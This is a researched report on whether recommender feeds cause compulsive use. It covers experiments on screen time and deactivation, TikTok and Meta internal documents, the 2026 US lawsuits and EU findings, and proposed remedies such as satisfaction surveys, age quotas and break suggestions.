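To detect self-control problems, the researchers offered people a way to limit their own future screen time. Setting a limit is free and brings no reward, so people have a reason to do it only if they expect to use an app for longer than they want. For anyone else, a limit could only prevent use they will want. If people set limits and their use falls, they were probably using the apps more than they had planned.

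According to the Hamilton Project's summary, the study sampled about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 in 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, during the three weeks they lasted. In the three weeks after they ended, use was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group, about a third of the original reduction. In the next three weeks it was 12 minutes lower, about a fifth. Access to limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

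Both reasons turned out to matter, and they reinforce each other. In a Brookings brief (2026), the three economists argue that habit formation compounds self-control problems over time. An unplanned half-hour tonight makes another one tomorrow a little more likely.

Allcott and colleagues estimated how much use comes from self-control problems by fitting a mathematical model of a user with both habits and self-control problems to the results. They then calculated how much the same people would use the apps if they always acted as they had planned. Use was 31% lower in this calculation, or about 47 minutes a day less for someone who spends two and a half hours a day on the apps. The estimate is larger than the effect of the limits because people were only partly aware of their self-control problems, and those who don't expect to exceed their planned use have little reason to set a limit.

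The 31% figure depends on the model as well as the data. Under the model, a person's plan is what they really want and a later departure from it is a mistake, but someone who plans to read for an hour and watches football instead may have no regrets. Some participants may also have set limits because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Still, people cut back when they can set binding limits on their own use, and this is stronger evidence of unwanted use than any measure of time spent.

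"Habit" also has a broader meaning here than in psychology, where it involves a cue that sets off the behaviour with little thought. If somebody took up running during the three paid weeks and kept running afterwards, their lower phone use would count as habit formation in the economic sense, because past use affected later use.

Most importantly for feeds, the experiment didn't vary the recommender. It covered browsers as well as ranked feeds, and the overrun could come from notifications, messages from friends or boredom. The 31% measures how much use people would prefer to avoid, whatever its cause.

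### How many people are addicted

That 31% is a share of use, not of users, so it doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicted. If everybody used an app moderately more than they planned, a large share of use would be unplanned even though nobody was addicted. If instead 2% of people used it all day and the rest used it exactly as much as they liked, some people would be addicted but most use would be intended.

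Estimates of how many people are addicted vary mainly with the definition. A 2021 meta-analysis of studies from 32 countries estimated the share at about 5% under the strictest scoring rules, which require a person to have every symptom on a questionnaire. The estimate rose to about 25% under lenient rules, which count anyone with several symptoms or a moderate total score.

In Anderson and Wood's study of Instagram, eight times as many people felt addicted as met the criteria for being at risk of addiction. Surveys that ask people whether they are addicted will therefore greatly overestimate how many are.

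This can be true even though Allcott and colleagues found that people underestimate their self-control problems, because the two findings concern different beliefs. A person can wrongly believe that she is addicted and also wrongly believe that she will put the phone down at ten tonight. She has a moderate, common problem that falls short of addiction.

Even if only 2% of the 400 million people who use Kuaishou each day were at risk, that would be 8 million people.

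### Leaving the app altogether

If feeds keep people on an app against their interests, people should feel better after leaving it. Several large experiments have tested this by paying people to deactivate their accounts. Facebook users who deactivated for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections freed up about an hour a day, and their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also used Facebook less after the experiment, which is further evidence of habit formation.

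In a larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election, some people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while a comparison group left for only the first week. Those who stayed off Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, and those who stayed off Instagram scored about 0.04 better. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The effect of leaving Facebook seemed larger for people over 35, undecided voters and people without a degree, though the researchers hadn't planned those comparisons.

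These experiments make it hard to argue that either service was making most of its users miserable in 2020, but they are compatible with serious harm to a few of them. For example, if 3% of people improved by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.06 standard deviations.

People who deactivate also lose messages from friends, event invitations, groups and news, as well as the feed. They fill the time with something else, which may be another feed. Their friends usually stay on the service, so leaving can mean missing out. A less compelling feed could help people more than leaving does, because they would keep the parts they value, or less, because they would keep whatever else was making them unhappy. Both pairs of figures were also measured during election campaigns, when Facebook was probably less pleasant than usual.

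### Short videos and attention

There is less experimental evidence on short-video apps than on Facebook, and most research on them is correlational. The largest recent synthesis, a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 71 studies with about 98,000 participants. People who used short videos more did worse on measures of cognition (average correlation −0.34), especially attention and impulse control. They also had worse mental health (average correlation −0.21).

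Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people in one variable that is statistically associated with the other. Short-video use therefore statistically accounts for about 12% of the differences in cognition and 4% of those in mental health. The 12% figure is fairly large for research of this kind.

A correlation between heavy viewing of short videos and poor attention doesn't show that the videos damage attention. People who already find it hard to concentrate may prefer videos that last 20 seconds, and people who find it hard to resist impulses will struggle to put any feed down. Poor sleep, loneliness or stress could cause both heavy viewing and poor attention. The way researchers measure use can also produce part of the correlation. Many studies of short videos use questionnaires about problematic use, which ask about loss of control and distress, so people who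 are distressed for any reason will tend to score higher.

Following the same people over time would help to show whether changes in viewing or in attention came first, but something else in their lives could still explain both. An experiment would have to change how much people watch, as the deactivation studies did, and then test their attention with a task instead of a questionnaire. Even then, it would show only the overall effect of short videos, not whether the cause was their length, the swiping, the lost sleep or the way the recommender arranged them.

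### How to test a combination of posts

Very little of this evidence concerns a particular mix or order of posts. Most of the experiments changed a whole ranking system or app, which changed many things at once.

| What researchers varied | What the comparison isolates | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed or newest first | The effect of ranking, given whom people follow | Better posts, the mix and the order |
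| Personalised feed or random posts | The effect of personalisation | Relevance to the user and any pull on impulse |
| Updated or frozen recommender | The gain from recent engineering | The many updates released together |
| Similar or mixed suggestions | The effect of similarity between neighbouring videos | Liking the topic and finding it hard to stop |
| Payments and limits | Habit formation and self-control problems | The feed, notifications, friends and boredom |
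| Account open or closed | The effect of the whole service | Everything the service contains |

A direct test would need three groups. The first would see the feed as the recommender arranged it, and the second would see the same posts in random order. The third would see different posts, also in random order, that viewers rate just as highly individually. Any difference between the first two groups would come from the order, and any difference between the second and third would come from the combination of posts.

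The groups would have to get their posts in small batches, with the order shuffled only within each batch. Otherwise people's early reactions would lead the recommender to choose different posts for each group, and after a few minutes the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of order. For the same reason, the recommender shouldn't learn from the shuffled groups during the test.

Session length alone wouldn't be enough, since people also stay longer with a better feed. The researchers would ask some users at the start how long they meant to stay, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, and ask others afterwards whether they wished they had stopped sooner, because asking everyone both questions might make people stop on time. They could also offer all three groups the limits from the digital addiction experiment. If the recommender's order makes it harder to stop, people in the first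 group should overrun more, regret it more and have more use for a limit. If the order just makes the feed more enjoyable, they should stay longer without any of these effects. Comparing how soon people come back over several weeks would show whether any effect grows into a habit.

The number of people such a test needs depends on the size of the effect. If 40% of people normally stay at least ten minutes longer than they intended, and the recommender's order raises that to 42%, about 9,600 people in each group would be enough to detect the change. If the order raises it only to 40.5%, the test would need about 154,000 in each group. The smaller effect is probably more realistic, because the effects were small when Kuaishou improved its choice of lists.

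Outside researchers have some of the tools. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to field experiments that reorder people's real feeds, and WatchLens lets researchers run their own feed. Recruiting 29,000 people for the easier version would be expensive but possible. However, browser extensions like the one Milli and colleagues used don't work in the phone apps where people watch most short videos, and a feed built by researchers has no recommender trained on millions of users. A company has both the app and the recommender. Kuaishou already sends its videos in batches of six, so it would only have to shuffle them for the first two groups.

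## What company documents, courts and regulators have established

Companies rarely publish what they know about compulsive use, but courts and regulators can make them hand over internal records. Since 2024, parts of these records have become public, mostly through lawsuits by American states. They are good evidence of what companies wanted from their services and of what some employees knew about compulsive use. They contain much less about whether the choice of posts does harm, as opposed to autoplay, endless scrolling or notifications. A European Commission case against TikTok, announced in November 2026, focuses on the choice of posts, but its findings are preliminary.

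### TikTok's 260 videos

The best-known figure became public through a faulty redaction. After an investigation by 14 attorneys general, states sued TikTok in October 2024 and blacked out the passages that used confidential company material. Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages of Kentucky's complaint by copying and pasting the hidden text, according to *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024). A judge then sealed the complaint.

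The hidden text included what TikTok called the "habit moment". According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, new users reach it when they watch 260 videos within a week of opening an account, and TikTok shared the figure in presentations about raising retention. Kentucky's lawyers drew the stronger conclusion that "in under 35 minutes, an average user is likely to become addicted", as quoted in MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction*.

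Watching 260 videos takes 35 minutes only if each lasts eight seconds and the user watches them all in one sitting (260 × 8 = 2,080 seconds). At 20 seconds a video, it would take 87 minutes, or about 12 minutes a day over the week. Kentucky also replaced "habit" with "addicted", although many people have a habit of opening an app without meeting the criteria for addiction.

Watching 260 videos may not cause the habit. Companies often find such thresholds by comparing new users who stay with those who leave. If TikTok did this, the number partly reflects users' existing tastes, because people who already love short videos watch more of them in the first week and are also more likely to stay. Pinterest's study of people who became regular users had the same weakness.

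The figure is still good evidence that TikTok measured how new users become regular users and wanted more of them to do so. But it is a count of videos regardless of their subject or order, so it doesn't support the idea that particular combinations form habits.

### What employees knew about compulsive use

TikTok's screen-time tool, which the company promoted as a safety measure, prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day. In tests, their average use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. Allyn and colleagues report that TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention, the same goals that "TikTok Algo 101" gives for the feed.

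The small drop doesn't mean that teenagers were content with almost two hours a day. In the digital addiction experiment, adults who could set their own limits cut their use by 16%. The ages and apps were different, but a limit that someone chooses in advance also restricts use more than a prompt that they can dismiss.

Some TikTok employees thought compulsive use was common. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) quotes the words "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" from a company record. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Released Excerpts from Internal TikTok Documents* includes statements that the product "has baked into it compulsive use" and that young users have little ability to regulate themselves. None of these quotations gives a rate, and the employees may not have used "compulsive" in the clinical sense.

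According to the documents, compulsive use also "correlates with" anxiety, weaker memory and a loss of analytical skills. This is no better evidence that compulsive use causes these problems than the published correlational studies are.

Massachusetts also quotes TikTok as recognising that users' "biggest usage deterrent is that they think the platform is addictive". TikTok therefore had a commercial reason to play down this worry, whether or not users were right. In Anderson and Wood's study, most of the Instagram users who felt addicted didn't meet the criteria for being at risk of addiction.

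All these quotations come from the company's opponents in court, who chose the most damaging ones. TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that Kentucky's complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He pointed to voluntary safeguards, including default screen-time limits. The company's test figures are harder to dismiss as selective quotation, because they show that such a safeguard changed little.

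In *Massachusetts v. Meta*, the state quotes an internal Meta document on long-term retention: "The young ones are the best ones." This is evidence that Meta wanted to keep young users, but it doesn't show how Meta ranked posts for them.

### The choice of posts in TikTok's files

The "coercive design tactics" in the Nebraska excerpts are infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications, which work in much the same way whatever the posts are about. Massachusetts calls six features coercive: those three, disappearing content, visible counts of social approval, and algorithms that maximise time spent.

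Employees tested how quickly the recommender narrows a feed. One followed several accounts devoted to sadness and pain, and reported dropping into a "negative" filter bubble, a feed dominated by similar videos, after 20 minutes. The employee had been in high spirits but wrote that so many negative videos lowered their mood. According to another document, it took 30 minutes of use in one sitting to enter a filter bubble.

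The recommender assembled this run of videos automatically, based on the accounts the employee followed and probably on what they watched. However, the employee was a single tester who went looking for sad videos, so the test can't show how often ordinary users get such a feed.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok changed its algorithm to show fewer "not attractive subjects" after an internal report noted a high volume of them in the main feed. If that is right, the content of a feed can reflect a deliberate preference of people at the company as well as patterns that a model has found in the logs.

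After an internal investigation into the sexual exploitation of minors on TikTok's livestreams, an official concluded that the content with the highest engagement "may not be the content we want on our platform". Viewers were sending these streamers paid gifts, so the incentive came from money as well as any recommendations.

*Massachusetts AG Unveils Internal TikTok Documents in Lawsuit Alleging Child Addiction Strategies*, by the law firm Hunton, describes an allegation that bears more directly on ranking. Someone at TikTok proposed a "non-personalized feed" that could have reduced compulsive use, but the company's leaders allegedly rejected it because of concerns about the business. Those concerns would have been reasonable, since people on the Indian app in Kalra's experiment spent 35% less time there when they got random posts. But a fall in use alone is not enough to tell how much of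 the lost viewing had been compulsive.

TikTok may have better evidence from its own test. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, of changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, who had watched a series of videos about sadness and suicide before he killed himself in February 2022, aged 16.

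His membership of that group can't show whether the changes would have saved him. But if TikTok assigned people to the group at random, it could compare a very large number of users who had the same autoplay, scrolling and notifications but different mixes of videos. That would isolate the effect of the choice of posts much better than comparing people who have the app with people who don't. TikTok could detect an effect on wellbeing only if it also measured wellbeing.

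### The American cases of 2026

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who says she became addicted to their services as a child. The verdict came a day after one in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

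Both companies have appealed the verdict and the $6 million in damages, according to WJNO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Meta disputes the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). That conclusion is about the design of whole services, and the damages award doesn't separate harm caused by the choice of posts from harm caused by anything else that might have kept the plaintiff on the apps.

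In August, a New Mexico judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to introduce safety measures for young people. The ruling concerns conditions across a state, which makes it broader than a verdict about one woman, but it isn't an estimate of how many people a feed harms. CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports that, days after the ruling, another court allowed thousands of other addiction suits to go ahead. That decision doesn't settle whether the claims in those suits are true.

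In a federal trial in Oakland, California, four of the 29 states that had sued Meta in 2023 were trying to prove that it designed Instagram and Facebook to keep young users hooked. The trial might have examined the recommender more closely. *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) lists recommendation systems among the features at issue, alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications.

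The trial ended without a verdict in its second week, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, as Ortutay reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying in defence of Meta's record. The payment is roughly one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta also agreed to put a "hard cap" on children's daily use, introduce pauses, limit "like" counts, and stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays.

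TikTok settled with Alabama in September, just before another trial. The state's lawyers had said the personalised algorithm was the main source of the app's "addictive properties" (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). Teenagers in Alabama will have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. They will also be able to choose a non-personalised feed, the kind of change that TikTok's leaders had allegedly rejected.

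The Oakland and Alabama cases both settled before a court could make findings about the recommender. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so the size of a settlement is poor evidence of how much harm the feed caused.

### Why a verdict is not a scientific finding

The Los Angeles jury decided whether two companies were liable for harm to one woman, whereas a scientist would ask what a feature does to people in general, how large the effect is and how often it occurs.

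Courts also accept more uncertainty than researchers do. In a California civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, and nine of the 12 jurors are enough for a verdict. Jurors who think there is a 55% chance that an app contributed substantially to someone's illness should side with the plaintiff on that point, while a researcher who thought there was a 55% chance that feeds cause depression would consider the question open. The app doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one, because California law generally requires only that it was a "substantial factor".

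Nobody can observe how the woman would have fared without the apps, or with the same apps and a different ranking. Researchers can estimate this in experiments with a control group, but jurors have to infer it from testimony, company records and rival experts. People who sue also tend to believe that an app has seriously harmed them, so even many verdicts in their favour would not show how common such harm is among all users.

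Liability also involves a judgement about how a company ought to behave. Two juries could accept the same facts about a feed and still disagree about whether its designers took reasonable care, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

The verdict is consistent with the small average gains in the deactivation experiments, because the apps could severely harm a few people and still have a small average effect. Jurors may also see internal records that researchers can't obtain. A reversal on a point of law wouldn't be scientific evidence that the apps are safe.

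### What the European Commission found

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the risks that their services create and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them, as Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). The European Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that a feed injured a particular person. A company can break the law by assessing a risk badly, even if nobody has measured the resulting harm.

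Three of the European Commission's preliminary findings in 2026 deal with recommenders. They appear in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* and *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*.

| Date | Service | Features at issue | What the Commission wants from the recommender |
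|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender | Unspecified changes |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender | Less focus on engagement |
| 6 November | TikTok | Recommender | More weight on what users say they want than on signals such as viewing time |

In February, the Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour. It criticised TikTok for ignoring possible warning signs, including how much minors use the app at night and how often people open it. A company that optimises for return visits would count frequent opening as a success, but frequency alone doesn't show whether it is a success or a warning sign.

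TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). *Press-Release Governance* (2026), an analysis on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and argues that the findings make more sense as a strategic and symbolic move.

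The November case is the most relevant to combinations of posts because the alleged harm comes from the sequence of videos, even if each would be acceptable alone. Officials told journalists that they had deliberately examined videos that were legal and followed TikTok's own rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". One such video can look harmless, but the officials said that seeing hundreds of them harms young or vulnerable people.

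Martin reports that the Commission obtained internal documents and data and worked with psychologists, psychiatrists and system design specialists to analyse around 20,000 videos. It concluded that TikTok's methods of diversifying the feed don't work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops having an effect after a while. One official said that investigators had enough information without the exact algorithm.

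Observing a feed's output is a reasonable way to show what the feed does, since it doesn't require knowing the code. Tracing that behaviour to a cause, such as a particular weight or training target, would require more access. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which means outside researchers can't check how closely the tests resembled ordinary use. This matters because a test account that always picks the saddest video will reach a rabbit hole sooner than most people would.

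The November findings concern a different harm from those in February. Someone might feel worse after 20 minutes of sad videos but close the app easily, while someone watching cooking clips might feel fine but be unable to stop. The November case supports the claim that a recommender can build a harmful sequence out of harmless-looking videos, but it doesn't establish that the sequence makes people stay longer or return sooner than they want to. The two harms could occur together, since students in Kim and Lee's small experiment had longer sessions when the suggestions were similar.

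All three findings are provisional. The companies can examine the evidence and reply. A final decision could lead to a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. The Commission is still investigating possible rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

### Can design be separated from content?

American plaintiffs have a legal reason to concentrate on features such as autoplay. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects editorial choices about which speech to publish. An endlessly scrolling page works the same way whatever is on it, so plaintiffs can challenge it without objecting to any particular post. Ranking is harder to challenge because it selects speech. This may partly explain why scrolling and notifications are so prominent in the lawsuits and settlements.

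Critics reply that the distinction is artificial, because nobody would scroll endlessly through posts that bored them. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, made a related free-speech argument when it sued Nebraska in May 2026 over a law on minors' use of social media. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) places the law in a long line of attempts to restrict "new forms of constitutionally protected expression", after earlier alarms about books, films, rock music and video games.

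Those examples are a good reason to be wary of moral panics, but unlike a recommender system, a novel doesn't adapt when a reader's attention drifts. Larry Magid, a safety advocate who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, told Sataua that he used to compare social media to chocolate, which is harmless in moderation, but that algorithms "change the whole nature of it". Yet when he switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, he found it boring and switched back, which supports the companies' defence that people value personalised ranking.

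The Commission's example shows why blame is hard to divide between content and design. Suppose that one dieting video does not harm a vulnerable viewer, and neither do a hundred woodworking videos, but a hundred dieting videos do. Removing the repetition would prevent all of the harm, and so would changing the subject. Either the repetition or the subject could therefore be blamed for all of it, so there is no single correct share to assign to the design. One can still ask which change would prevent the harm while restricting the least speech. Spacing out the dieting videos would keep all of them available.

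In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court majority treated a feed that a platform compiles under its own content standards as expression, but left open whether the same applies to feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave. Real feeds combine the two approaches. Facebook's engineers, for example, have demoted misleading headlines within a ranking that relies mostly on predicted behaviour.

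## Changing the objective or the feed

If a court or regulator tells a company to make its feed less compulsive, engineers can train the ranking models on a different signal, limit what the models may show, judge new versions by different measurements, or let users choose the feed. Most of these remedies keep a system that searches for the highest score, and that system may find posts that raise the new score without helping anyone.

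### Asking whether people are satisfied

A company can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a Kuaishou system that shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" below some videos. Users can tap "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". The question appears only after they have watched seven seconds or half of the video.

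The question appears on about 0.5% of video views and gets a response less than 2% of the time, so there is at most one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the viewing data would outweigh these answers, so EASQ gives them a small, separate set of parameters that the viewing data can't change. This part of the model learns to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones, and a further training step pushes the main ranking to do the same.

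In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% in one setting and 0.53% in the other, while "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13% respectively. Time in the app rose by 0.40% and 0.34%, and LT7, the average number of active days in a week, rose by about 0.04% in both. These gains in use are about the same as those from SWIM, the Kuaishou evaluator that favours lists people are likely to keep watching.

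The test doesn't show whether EASQ reduces compulsive use, because the team didn't measure regret or how long people had meant to stay. Total time rose, so compulsive use could have fallen only if other use grew by more. That could have happened if the videos got better. But someone who meant to watch for ten minutes and watched for ninety could truthfully tap "Satisfied" on every video and still regret watching for so long. Meta's survey question about whether people expected to come back for more of the same was also about a single video.

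Li and colleagues compared the answers with behaviour and found that people watched and liked videos more than usual when they called them satisfying. This suggests the answers aren't random. But the more closely the answers follow behaviour, the less they can correct a system that already trains on it.

### Ranking by what people would like to want

People can enjoy a post and still wish they preferred something else. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes two models trained on 898 people's ratings of 52 news articles. One predicts what a person "actually" wants to read, and the other predicts what they would "ideally" want to read. The models learned to predict someone's ratings of ten articles from their reactions to the other 42.

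The researchers then gave 6,488 new participants one recommendation each, chosen at random or based on either their predicted actual preferences or their predicted ideal preferences. For example, the ideal model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed.

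| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

This is good evidence that a company can train on people's ideals, and that the result differs from training on their impulses. It is weaker evidence that people would keep using such a feed on their phones. The researchers told participants that they had to read an article, and let them choose between the recommended one and a random one from a set of ten. Of the people with an "ideal" recommendation, 60% chose the random article. Everyone then read the recommended article, so the ratings include those from people who had turned it down. In real life, they could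 have opened another app. The higher score for using the service again also reflects whether people said they would return after reading one article, not whether they did.

A system trained on these ratings might learn to favour posts that people like to think they read. The ratings also only compare articles with one another, not with stopping and going to sleep, so a feed of excellent history lectures could still keep a person up until three in the morning.

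### Signals that take months to pay off

Companies already use some signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual posts. Most also used quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it, for example by how much it resembles clickbait.

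Short tests can make quality signals look worse than they are. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. In both cases, engineers who looked only at the first few weeks would have picked the version that led to less use later.

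In these cases, the company's interests matched its users', because people tire of trashy videos. A quality score does less to limit good videos that people can't stop watching, since removing those might lower use permanently.

Predicted survey answers can also be inaccurate. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. A ranker that picks the posts with the highest predictions from hundreds of candidates will therefore pick many that the model overrates, as list evaluators do.

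Some signals are harder to exploit. Facebook found that comments that appealed to people across the political spectrum tended to be higher quality than those that appealed to one side. A post that enrages half the audience would do badly on this measure. Facebook also trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the "X" on a post. People give such feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions, but the model cut inflammatory viral content by 8% to 10% and produced a 3.3% increase in a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time.

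Training directly on wellbeing would be much harder. Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most tests to detect. Workshop participants had more success with narrow aims, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers. Another narrow aim would be to reduce the number of people who stay an hour longer than they intended. Some companies already ask people about their last session when they next open the app, so they could also ask whether it ran longer than intended.

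### Limits that a high score can't override

LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI safety, had a small version of the same problem when it added recommendations to its front page. As a developer explains in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, the system came from an outside company, and the team couldn't see how it worked. In a randomised test, people shown its recommendations clicked on posts 20% to 30% more often than the control group. The team then looked at the recommendations and found that the system had achieved this by repeatedly showing people the most clickbait-like posts.

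The developers rotated the recommendations and set quotas for age. Half of the recommended posts had to be more than a year old, 30% between 30 days and a year old, and 20% less than 30 days old. The click rate fell, but the team kept the limits because the recommendations looked better.

A sufficiently clickable title can make up for a penalty of, say, ten points on new posts, but it can't get a post recommended once the quota for its age group is full. Within each age group, though, the system can still choose the most clickable posts. Readers' votes didn't help, because people voted on clickbait at least as much as on other posts. The developers had to read and judge the recommendations themselves, which no company could do for 100 million videos.

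The team also still faced the temptation to chase clicks. It later found that people clicked on posts they had opened but not finished about 10% of the time, compared with about 4% for other posts, and it expected to try recommending some of the unfinished posts again. That could help readers finish something they value, or it could bring back posts whose titles were better than their contents, and the click rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

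Limits can also protect the people most exposed to a problem, which suits harms that fall on a small minority. Cunningham and colleagues mention a change to YouTube's recommender designed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than lower the average.

Penalising a recommender for changing what users want has worked in simulation, where researchers could calculate what users would have wanted under a different feed. A real service would have to estimate this for each person, and the optimiser could exploit mistakes in the estimate.

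### When to suggest a break

Most large platforms can remind users to take a break, usually at times the users set themselves. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose that the recommender should learn when to do this. They borrow the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Foxes multiply when there are plenty of rabbits, eat too many of them and then starve, which lets the rabbits recover. Here, use of the app takes the place of the foxes and the user's interest takes the place of the rabbits:

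change in use = use × [β × interest × (1 − p) − α]

change in interest = interest × [γ × (1 − interest) − δ × use × (1 − p)]

Interest runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of requests for which the app suggests a break instead of showing a post. Good posts raise use at a rate β, and use falls on its own at a rate α. Interest recovers at a rate γ, and watching lowers it at a rate δ.

Use and interest rise and fall in turn, then settle where both changes are zero. Solving for that point gives

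steady use = (γ/δ) × 1/(1 − p) × [1 − (α/β)/(1 − p)]

Steady use is highest when the share of breaks, p, is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if α/β is a half or more. Suppose α/β is 0.4 and γ/δ is 10 requests a day. Without breaks, the user settles at 6 requests a day. The best share of breaks is 0.2, which raises this to 6.25. But one request in five now brings a break, so the user sees only 5 posts a day instead of 6.

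At this optimum, interest settles at exactly half its maximum. The standard fishery model gives the same rule for the largest sustainable catch. The aim here is similar, since the system lets people's interest recover so that it can draw on it for longer.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on simulated users built from a million real film ratings. Breaks raised long-term engagement by about 6.0%. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold did almost as well, at 5.7%, but only with a threshold chosen in hindsight. A slightly lower threshold did harm. The simulated users respond to breaks according to the model's equations, but real people may carry on, as most teenagers apparently did when TikTok's 60-minute prompt cut their average use by only 1.4%.

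Even if people followed suggestions to take a break, the system would make those suggestions only when breaks increased engagement. It would never suggest a break to someone who wanted to stop but wouldn't use the app more afterwards.

### Comparisons that last a year

YouTube's and Facebook's experience with quality scores suggests that companies should wait longer before judging a change. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025) proposes making this compulsory. Each platform would keep a representative group of users on a frozen version of the service for at least 12 months, and start a new group every year. The frozen group would receive only changes meant to prevent immediate harm, such as worsening eating disorders. The platform would then publish how the group compared with other users on retention, survey answers, and measures of harm or benefit such as wellbeing.

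A company could cheat by not retraining the frozen version's models on new data. The frozen version's recommendations would then get worse, and the current feed would look better by comparison. Moehring and colleagues therefore want an independent auditor to inspect both versions.

Even an honest comparison would cover only the changes made that year, so it would miss the problem if the feed was already hard to put down for both groups at the start. If the changes made the feed harder to put down, retention might rise, and the company could present this as a success. The survey answers would be more informative. For countries outside the United States, the report also suggests a much closer measure of compulsive use, which combines the number of people who use a service for excessive hours or at night with their answers about regret and lost sleep.

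Companies would rather not wait a year to measure long-run effects. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from tests of up to two weeks. Its example is a streaming service that adds an advert between videos. People click on the adverts at first, then learn to ignore them, while some get annoyed and leave the service.

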